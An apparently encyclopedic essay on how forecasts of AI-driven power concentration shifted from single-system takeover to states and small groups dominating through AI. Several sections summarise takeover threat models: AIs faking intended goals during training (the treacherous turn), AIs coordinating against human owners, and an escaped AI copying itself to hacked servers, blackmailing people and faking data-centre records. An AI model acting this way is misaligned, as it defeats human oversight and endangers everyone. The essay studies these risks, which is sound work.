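# From a single AI taking over to states and small groups dominating through AI: how forecasts changed after 2020

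## Background: the single-system forecast before 2020

People who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have argued since the early 2000s about who would hold power once machines outperformed humans at most intellectual work. Before 2020 the best-known forecast was that a single AI system, built by one project, would improve itself faster than anyone could follow and end up in control of the world. After 2020 many writers turned to the danger that a leading state, a company or a small group of people would use AI to dominate everyone else.

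Two writers did most to shape the earlier forecast. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied much of the vocabulary and set out the argument at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held the starkest version of the view. Both had capable critics from the beginning.

### The vocabulary

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability once AI does the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1965 paper, which is the starting point for Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. A project that came out of takeoff far enough ahead would have what Bostrom called a decisive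 strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it completely dominate the world if it chose to.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition is deliberately broad. It could include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world, or even a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. But much of his case was historical (bands grew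 into chiefdoms, then city-states, then nations), so readers can infer little about AI in particular from his estimate.

Outcomes with one dominant centre of power are unipolar. Outcomes with several centres that check one another are multipolar.

Forecasts often conflate three questions: how many centres of power remain, whether humans or AI systems rule, and how the winner gained power. A single-system takeover, in which one AI with its own goals gains control of the world, is unipolar and leaves no human in charge. A human takeover, in which a person or small group gains control by using AI that obeys them, can be just as unipolar. An AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans, may involve one system or several.

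| Outcome | Centres of power | Who rules | Typical route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | One | An AI | One system improves itself past every rival |
| Takeover by many AIs | One or several | AIs | AI systems as a group outgrow humans |
| Human takeover of the world | One | A person or small group | The group uses obedient AI to seize control |
| Dominance by a leading state | One | A government | The state turns a technological lead into military or economic supremacy |
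| World government by consent | One | Elected or appointed humans | States agree to pool authority |
| Balance of power | Several | States and firms | Technology spreads before anyone gets far ahead |

### Why a fast takeoff favours one project

Bostrom's case that one project might come to dominate all others rests mostly on comparing how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. He gauges that lead from past technology races, in which the leader has been a few months to a few years ahead, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for an online reading group.

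If two projects go through the same takeoff at the same pace, the fraction the rival has left when the leader finishes equals the leader's head start divided by the length of takeoff. If the head start is longer than takeoff, the rival hasn't started. With a six-month head start and a one-month takeoff, the leader finishes five months before the rival begins, and nothing comparable exists anywhere else. If takeoff lasts a year, the rival is halfway through when the leader finishes. If it lasts five years, the rival has completed 54 of the 60 months and has a tenth left.

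Even a lag of a tenth of the takeoff can matter. If, for illustration, ability grows a millionfold over the takeoff at a steady exponential rate, a rival that lags by a tenth of that period is weaker than the leader by a factor of about four, the tenth root of a million. A rival that lags by half the period is weaker by a factor of a thousand. If growth speeds up, more of the gain comes near the end, and the rival ends up weaker than in this example. Bostrom expected growth to speed up after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. According to a blog summary of the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), he concluded that this raised the chance of the leader gaining a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

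The arithmetic assumes that the gap between rivals stays constant, but in practice it would change. Technological diffusion, the spread of ideas through trade, copying, leaks and theft, can narrow it, and governments may regulate a leader or confiscate its winnings. But a project that is far enough ahead may find it easy to stay there. Bostrom claimed that even a group watching its rival closely would need months to change its approach. Larks, a member of Grace's reading group, asked why a group with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another member, Daniel Filan, replied that the group might take a while to admit that its own method was losing, and that the code might depend on the leader's particular hardware, though neither reason guarantees a delay of months.

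The same readers looked to historical precedents to judge how large a lead would be enough. Joshua Fox offered Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease did much of the killing and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who came to the thread years later, thought the rebels made the comparison better, because an AI would have human allies too. He wrote that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. In that case, it would be hard to tell an AI takeover from a human one while it was happening.

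Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it, partly because it might be less risk-averse. Larks illustrated this with the United States in 1945, when it was briefly the only nuclear power. Its leaders would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of world hegemony or destruction. An AI that lacked their risk aversion and cared about the very long future might accept it.

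### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The fullest argument over the single-system forecast took place in late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the forecast on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly and vastly improving its own abilities.

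Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves its own tools in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who openly meant to use better computer tools to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

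Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software helped engineers without improving the brains that did the inventing. He saw the same pattern in the history of life, where evolution improved animals without much improving evolution itself, and people improved technology without redesigning the human mind. An AI able to rewrite its own code would break the pattern, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off, is above one. He thought self-improving AI could cross that threshold without much warning. Extra hardware might add to the sudden gain. He noted that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

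Yudkowsky needed a further argument to show that *one* system would win. He claimed that AI programs with different designs could not readily exchange what they had learned, so each system's improvements would stay within it and compound. He pointed to the field in 2008, when programmers could get raw data off the shelf but almost never ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program. This was a fair description at the time, but the forecast also required the incompatibility to last until takeoff. Yudkowsky granted that it might not, but put the burden of proof on anyone who said it wouldn't.

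Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its few most important design features, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it holds. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers across the industry share standards and content, the whole AI sector may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. For one project to win alone, it would need many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Hanson estimated that a system able to take over the world would have to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, which would take about 33 doublings. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which he called nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky replied that human thinking is full of visible flaws, and that fixing them could speed up the mental part of science at least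 a thousandfold. Hanson answered that finding flaws isn't enough to build a better mind, just as knowing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car.

Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. In the reply printed under the post, Yudkowsky credited the idea to Good but neither confirmed nor corrected the number. Hanson's own estimate was only for this narrow scenario. He thought the first machine intelligence was more likely to come from emulation, the copying of human brains into software, and he expected enormous change in any case, perhaps a shift within the next century to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He put the chance that the historical pattern behind that projection would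 not continue at between a quarter and a half.

Speed was not quite as central to Yudkowsky's argument as the word "foom" suggests. He wrote that the argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

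Late in the exchange, Yudkowsky argued that humans would be in trouble even if Hanson was right and many AIs grew together, trading improvements as they went. Nobody could install those improvements in a biological brain, and AIs that did not care about people could agree among themselves to cut them out. The result would be an AI takeover in a multipolar world. Hanson thought this would be far from easy, because AIs would depend on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with one another, and exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. By the end of 2008, the two men therefore disagreed both about how concentrated power would become and about how safe humans would be if it stayed dispersed.

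Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time in person, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience was closely divided. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports a vote of 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards. He adds that the shift probably means little, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. Other people who worried about AI also leaned towards Hanson's view on this point. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicted a "soft takeoff", with many sectors of society adapting together to gradual advances, but did not rule out a single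 project racing ahead.

### Slow takeoff, and Kokotajlo's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for dispersed growth in a guest passage for Grace's reading group in 2014. He wrote that new technology usually spreads across the world, or in wartime across a coalition. A small group with a clever invention still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually earns more by selling the invention than by hoarding it. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive, since a thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

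One reader, Diego Caleiro, objected that a project would not have to outproduce the whole economy to take over. Matching the world's armies might be enough, and a project that could steal faster than the world economy grew might not need to produce anything. Christiano thought it more likely that other people would seize a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with theft on that scale. But he granted that if AI research suddenly went from being a minor resource to being nearly the only one that mattered, a company that had held 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90%.

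*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and argued that the second was more likely. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build slightly worse versions of a world-changing AI first. Those versions would also transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the full version would. Whoever built the full version would therefore face rivals who already had something nearly as good.

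"Slow takeoff" is a misleading term. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as the world economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained. In Christiano's picture, the upheaval also begins earlier than in a fast takeoff, because weaker AI has already changed everything by the time the most powerful systems appear. He summarized this in the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress," which he and Yudkowsky argued over in 2021. Believers in a fast takeoff pictured a world more like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

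By 2019 some readers had concluded from Christiano's work that no single project could ever dominate in a slow takeoff, a stronger claim than his argument supports. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this conclusion while accepting Christiano's slogan that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that there was still a chance of 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would be *able* to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

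He began his argument with military history, claiming that at several moments in the past three centuries the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. He rated Germany in 1939 about 400 Elo points above the whole world of 1910, a lead that in chess means winning roughly nine games in ten. Fleets became obsolete within about a decade. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and history now moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in future.

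Critics objected that a project could not get that far ahead without out-inventing everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answers with a small model in which projects choose whether to publish or hoard each discovery, and each can use its own hoard plus everything public. If a hundred projects each make one discovery a month and publish it, while a leader makes two and keeps both, then after a year everyone has the same 1,200 public discoveries and the leader has 24 more. The leader is ahead even though the others together made fifty times as many discoveries. This answers the objection as critics stated it, but it doesn't show that 24 extra discoveries would win a war. For that, hoarded discoveries would have to speed up further discovery, an effect that Kokotajlo described in words but left out of the model.

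The argument then depends on the leading project keeping its work secret. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to become 10 or 100 times more frequent because technology moved faster, since people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. He also did not expect the need for money to force a project into the open, and pointed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he said was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought whole economies leak far more than single AI projects do. To the objection that rivals might pool their research against the leader, he replied that a successful coalition would itself be a project, though he conceded that a very broad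 one would stretch the word.

The weakest step in Kokotajlo's argument is the arithmetic. In the scenario he considered realistic, leaks cut a one-year lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of lead in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, as he assumed, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Reaching his own thirty-year threshold would require progress at least 60 times as fast, which is in the upper part of his range. He may have had a higher speed in mind, since he wrote that things would be moving very quickly by then. He called the post an argument by analogy and said he was not very confident in it. It does show that a slow takeoff lowers the odds of a decisive advantage without ruling one out, and that much then depends on how well the leader keeps secrets.

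### States and small groups in the early texts

The possibility of people using AI to dominate others had been in print from the start, so the turn toward human rulers after 2020 was a change of emphasis. Bostrom's 2005 paper describes a "single state (or elite group, or an individual)" that gains a decisive lead through superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology, uses it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources, and may become a singleton in the process. Bostrom argues that this would be worse than an ordinary tyranny because there would be no other states to overtake the singleton, invade it or take in people who flee. With good enough surveillance and other security technology, it might also last forever.

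The 2008 debate also covered governments, mostly in guest posts by the researcher Carl Shulman. He considered a project that learns to run emulated engineers for less than the wages of human ones. Let s be the research effort spent so far, h the project's computing hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s accumulates. Research proceeds at the rate ds/dt = h·e. In the simplest case, where e is proportional to s, a project with ten times the hardware doubles s ten times as often. The advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, and Shulman thought that would be a state. He expected that a national government could give its own project a large share of the country's server farms, and that governments would use national security laws to take the technology from any private firm known to have it.

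In the comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman applied the reasoning to international politics. He argued that states able to disarm all others safely would tend to do so, and that an unstable arms race toward a winner-take-all technology could end well only through treaties backed by inspection or through trust in the leading developer's motives. He also said he would not be surprised if a small ruling elite, such as North Korea's top ten thousand party members, kept the future's resources for itself. Hanson called an earlier remark of Shulman's a crazy paranoid rant. He thought emulation was no more winner-take-all than any other technology that lowers costs, and that talk of extinction made sense only to people already imagining a war.

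Yudkowsky also considered a race between countries. In one version, the first country to develop working emulated researchers has a one-day lead. If the researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, an hour gives them more than a year of thinking, which they can use to make themselves faster. He wrote that even a 50% improvement in hardware could become "the key to world domination". But he didn't really believe in this scenario, because he expected somebody to build an unfriendly AI first and the world to end shortly afterwards.

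According to Grace's summary of his book, Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it. He expected that great powers which saw an intelligence explosion coming would want to monitor the leading projects or take them over, though small secret projects would be harder to find. Among the factors that could widen a leading project's advantage, he included AI that solves problems of loyalty, an idea that later became central to writing on coups. Larks noted that a government can nationalise the most successful projects more easily than it can ban all of them, which pushes governments toward racing.

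AI races already had a separate literature before 2020. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote about competition between AI teams in 2013, and Allan Dafoe's 2018 work on AI governance dealt with rivalry between states. Bostrom's book also models a race, and *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the same reading group, included a question about whether the model captured what would happen without a large effort to coordinate.

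Most of these authors still treated human rulers as a secondary concern because they expected the AI to be harder to control. Kokotajlo argued in one post that a single project could still gain the power to take over the world, but when he asked whether he expected some human group to do so, he answered "No". He was worried that an AI with its own goals, inside the leading project, might do it. He thought that people who did control their AI might choose not to take over, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

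## 2020 to 2022: researchers lower their odds on the single-system scenario

By 2020 Christiano, Kokotajlo and others had published conflicting accounts of how AI might go wrong, and it was unclear which accounts their colleagues believed. That August, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and AI governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Some of the 135 were independent, and the rest worked at about a dozen organisations, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy.

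### The August 2020 survey

Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity had died out or had fallen permanently and drastically short of its potential. They then estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had led to the catastrophe. Two of the five came from the two-part blog post *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019).

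| Scenario | What happens | Who drives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | One AI |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence; once capable enough, the AIs fail catastrophically and humans lose all control or die out | Many AIs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Many AIs |
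| War | AI makes a war between humans far worse | Humans |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Humans |

The first is Bostrom's original scenario, in which a single AI with hostile goals, in the survey's wording, "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination" and leaves a future with very little that people value. Clarke and his colleagues later thought the name "Superintelligence" was probably wrong for this scenario, because Bostrom's book describes many and this is just the one most readers remember.

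Respondents gave the five named scenarios similar odds, with median estimates between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other" was 20%. Medians need not add up to 100%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because a few respondents gave very high estimates. Some of the "other" scenarios that respondents described in their comments had never appeared in public.

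Individual researchers' answers were much less evenly spread across the options than these figures suggest. Every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three options. A quarter of respondents gave the single-system scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds for a fair die).

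Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had seen the unpublished paper, reported respondents' estimates of the overall risk in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Alexander, 2021). The median respondent put the chance of any AI catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. If a single-system takeover accounts for about a tenth of that, its probability is around 1%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. The 1% figure is close to the upper limit Hanson used in 2008 for a narrower scenario.

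AI systems with bad goals were still the main concern. The median respondent gave the three AI-driven scenarios a combined 50%, while the two human-driven scenarios, war and misuse, together averaged between 30% and 36%. Alexander was surprised that war and misuse hadn't ranked higher, because people could do terrible things with AI before the stranger possibilities arose. He also noticed that respondents in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical researchers somewhat more about AI pursuing the wrong goals. He estimated the difference from the graphs at roughly 10% versus 15%, so the balance between human-driven and AI-driven scenarios depended partly on who took the survey.

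These results can't yield a probability of human takeover, because "misuse" covered both a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon and a dictator who uses AI to crush dissent forever. A respondent might have had either in mind.

### What the 69% can show

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single-system scenario since their first year in the field. This is the most direct evidence from the period that people changed their minds. But respondents were relying on memory, some from much longer ago than others, and people often remember their old views as simpler than they were. The 69% also includes everyone who reported a drop of any size, whether from 90% to 5% or from 20% to 19%.

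A bigger difficulty is that the estimates were conditional on a catastrophe, so the single-system scenario's share could fall even if researchers thought it just as likely as before. A researcher might at first give single-system takeover a 4% chance and all other AI catastrophes together another 4%. If she later raised the others to 16% and left single-system takeover at 4%, its share of the total would fall from half to a fifth.

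According to Clarke and his colleagues, almost all the scenarios except the single-system one had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Researchers who joined the field before then may well have started with that one famous scenario and shifted some of its probability to each new one. The survey team warned that the 69% figure did not necessarily mean respondents believed less in fast takeoff, since they might have come to expect some other disaster first.

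The definition of catastrophe was also a problem, because it covered anything that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, that includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. When a reader pointed this out, the survey team agreed that the wording was unclear and said they didn't know how respondents had interpreted it.

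The respondents also belonged to a small community whose members read one another's work. Their answers are good evidence of what that community had come to believe by 2020, but not of what AI researchers in general or governments believed.

### Christiano: control slips away to many systems

Christiano began *What failure looks like* by saying that failure will "probably not" look like the familiar image of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

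The first part of his post begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. Trial and error doesn't help anyone find out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it makes people far better at the first kind of task but helps less with the second. In his scenario, companies' AI raises profits, at first by serving customers and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police AI reduces the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors still own their shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect.

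People notice these problems and correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and people have to leave them to trial and error too. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because for some time they really are getting richer.

The second part is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence would perform well in order to be trusted with more. Its behaviour in training may therefore look the same as that of a system with the goals its designers intend. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that they would arise by default. They might be common because many different goals would lead a system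 to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its designers intend. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, and it might instil roughly the right goals before the system was sophisticated enough to fake them.

Such systems would be useful for years. They would become dangerous once society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, they would have more to gain from holding power after a breakdown than from continuing to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might trigger the failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, with military leaders one day finding that automated forces ignore an order. One critic complained that this account made the outcome sound bloodless, since any effective army would by then consist of robots, giving AI systems in conflict with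 humanity overwhelming force.

A later reviewer of the post recognised in it Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. In the post's version, the reviewer wrote, this happened "piecemeal across Society". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the process to handing work over to 100 billion employees. He said that even if humans later wanted to take the work back, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AIs that didn't want them to.

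Christiano's account assumes that AI is already in broad use when things go wrong, which he wrote becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. If takeoff was fast enough, he still expected something closer to the single-system scenario, with the same basic failures occurring inside one AI lab.

### Critch: competition with nobody in charge

AI researcher Andrew Critch treated the speed of takeoff and the number of powerful actors as separate matters in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Some of its stories unfold over years and others over months. All of them are multipolar, and in none does a single AI, company or government cause human extinction.

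In his main story, the Production Web, software companies sell tools that automate management, and firms that refuse them fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading with one another in materials, construction and robots, and eventually form a self-sufficient network. Customers get plenty of cheap goods, so regulators who judge companies by consumer welfare find no harm. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to switch off. The companies gradually use up or destroy what people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

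Critch then varied the details to see whether the ending would change. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the new firms, and some countries loosen their regulations to attract them. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either follow or lose importance. People die out in every version, and Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agent takes each step. He compared it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. He concluded that making any one company's AI safe wouldn't be enough, and that somebody would also have to weaken the competitive pressure.

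The fast version of Critch's scenario takes little more than a year. Automated trading organisations reach agreements with almost every major company by day 150. About a year in, they broker the nuclear disarmament of every nuclear state, using armed drones to pressure reluctant leaders. Three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet among themselves to avoid fighting. Critch granted that a singleton could build such factories too, but thought several competitors were more likely to, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

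One reader asked why competition would make a firm whose AI served its owners end up using its resources against them, since that firm could automate just as fully as its rivals, trade in the same network and produce about as efficiently. This is a serious gap in the story if competition alone is supposed to cause the disaster. Critch partly fills it by making the firms' true objectives an opaque product of their training, but then the disaster depends on AIs with the wrong goals as well as on market pressure. If the AIs obeyed, the owners would keep control of enormous wealth, which is closer to a human takeover than to extinction.

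States appear in Critch's post mainly as victims of the process. In a story he called a flash war, two countries each set up an automated system to detect attacks and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, so neither country gains anything, let alone world domination. Leaving the decision to human officers doesn't prevent this if the faulty system gives them false information.

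### Karnofsky: ordinary AIs in enormous numbers

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had imagined a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than any human. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could also take over if there were enough of them.

His calculation works because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Starting from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes about 10^30 calculations to train, and needs 10^14 a second to run. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and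 10% of the world's working-age population.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure for that input alone would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. He noted, though, that using all of her central assumptions would give a larger population than his, at a later date. He also regarded the first few hundred million copies as a starting point, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more AIs on the hardware they had, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

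Because humans could try to switch off the servers, the AIs would need somewhere safe, which Karnofsky called an AI headquarters. They might persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting land and computers for them, fake a company's data centre records to make it look as if they were working for the company, or strike a deal with a government.

Karnofsky also took up the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, and the balance of power would protect everyone. He thought this was a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology. But it fails if the AIs side with one another against their owners, because then only the total strength of AIs against humans matters. That condition is the weak point of his argument, because he only asked readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, designers consistently built AIs that would coordinate to overthrow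 humanity, and left the reasons for later essays. He showed how dangerous a coordinated population of AIs would be, but gave no probability that AIs from rival firms and countries would coordinate.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also tentatively objects that Karnofsky left out the likely geopolitics, and so much of the disorder that would surround hundreds of millions of AI copies doing research. If governments seized this technology from private firms, as Shulman had predicted in 2008, the copies would be working for a state well before they had a chance to rebel.

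Karnofsky's essay does allow for a takeover that begins with a single AI, even one that never becomes smarter than a person. If people were cautious and ran only a few human-level AIs, most of the world's computers would be available to one that escaped. It could copy itself onto hacked servers, recruit a few human allies, make money and rent more machines, with little competition for them. Karnofsky thought this was in many ways the more dangerous situation.

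### Many AIs, and still few human rulers

These writers now described takeovers by many AI systems instead of one, but not yet by humans using AI. Karnofsky was even trying to draw attention to the threat from AI itself, because he wrote for people who could easily imagine humans misusing AI but found a war between AI and humanity comical. He made the case again a year later in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, which also had a segment on how AI that does what it's told could be catastrophic.

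*How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (2021) introduces a comparison of seven prominent scenarios, five of which involve many AI systems: both parts of Christiano's post, another of his stories, and Critch's slow and fast economies. The other two are the old story of a sudden breakthrough and Kokotajlo's argument that a slow takeoff could still leave one project dominant. The comparison covers only futures in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most important decisions, so it excludes scenarios in which a human rules.

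### Christiano's odds in 2021

In the spring of 2021, Christiano answered readers' questions online in *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* (2021). One reader asked him to assume that AI had driven humanity extinct and to explain why. He guessed that developers hadn't even followed the best methods known at the time, and that things had gone wrong gradually while everyone yelled about it. In his scenario, no system seizes power in a single dramatic move, and the problems that remain at the end are fairly obvious, though "not quite obvious enough that institutions can respond intelligently to them".

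Another reader asked Christiano for the probabilities of several ways AI might bring the world to a point of no return before economic growth had visibly accelerated. He gave the first, a fast takeoff, "maybe 25%", but warned that all his figures were unreliable and "made up on the spot". A fast takeoff here is the opposite of his slow takeoff, so a one-year doubling of the world economy would start before a four-year doubling had finished. The 25% is therefore his estimate for a pattern of economic growth, not for any project or country gaining a decisive lead, although a fast takeoff would make such a lead easier to get.

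In the same session, Christiano gave a second estimate that is closer to that question. He put "perhaps 5%" on the possibility that those who held certain powerful AI technologies would deploy them so narrowly that world growth did not meaningfully speed up. He found this hard to imagine because they would need a very large lead to outcompete another country that used the same technology across its whole economy. The 5% does not include the chance that a country pulls ahead of the world by using AI in every industry.

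Donald Hobson, a reader, replied that a leader might hold its technology back even without an enormous lead. It might capture little of the technology's value by selling it, or extra money might not speed up its research, because the best researchers could be too committed to their own project to leave at any price and chip owners might refuse to sell. Using a technology in public might also teach rivals how it works and help them catch up, which would give a leader whose main aim was to stay ahead good reason to keep its best systems to itself.

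## 2023 to early 2025: the argument that a leading state could gain military dominance

A leader in AI that keeps its best systems to itself still needs a way to turn them into power over other people. From 2023, a handful of writers argued that the leader would probably be a state and that it would gain this power through military means.

### Shulman's interviews

Carl Shulman, who had predicted in 2008 that governments would take AI projects out of private hands, argued in two long podcast interviews that a leading state could gain military dominance. The first was with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023. Its second half, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023), is mostly about how AI systems with their own goals might take over. In Shulman's account, a government would let AI run a huge robot army because it feared other governments. Industry and technology would grow so quickly that a major power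 left out of the expansion "would be helpless before another one that had undergone it". A country a year or two ahead could put off building dangerous armies, but it might build them once its rivals drew close.

In forecasts from this stage, a dominant state was mainly a step toward AI takeover, and much of the military detail was also about takeover. Shulman described how rogue AIs could strengthen the few countries that sided with them, for instance by analyzing sensor data well enough to find the submarines and truck-mounted missiles on which nuclear deterrence depends. But a government whose AI obeyed it could use the same methods, and a year later Shulman described how one state might disarm another.

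The second interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), discusses how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, could strengthen a country. Shulman expected vast numbers of cheap AI researchers to speed up invention, and robots to end the shortage of workers that limits how many factories a country can usefully build.

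Weapons that need no human operator can also be much smaller. Nobody could supply pilots for 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice, and an enemy might block their radio links, so the drones would have to steer themselves. With enough factories, a country could have thousands of interceptors for every missile aimed at it, and send tiny drones behind a rival's lines to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Shulman thought a conflict with a country one or two years behind "might be no contest". The leader could disable the rival's forces with few casualties on either side.

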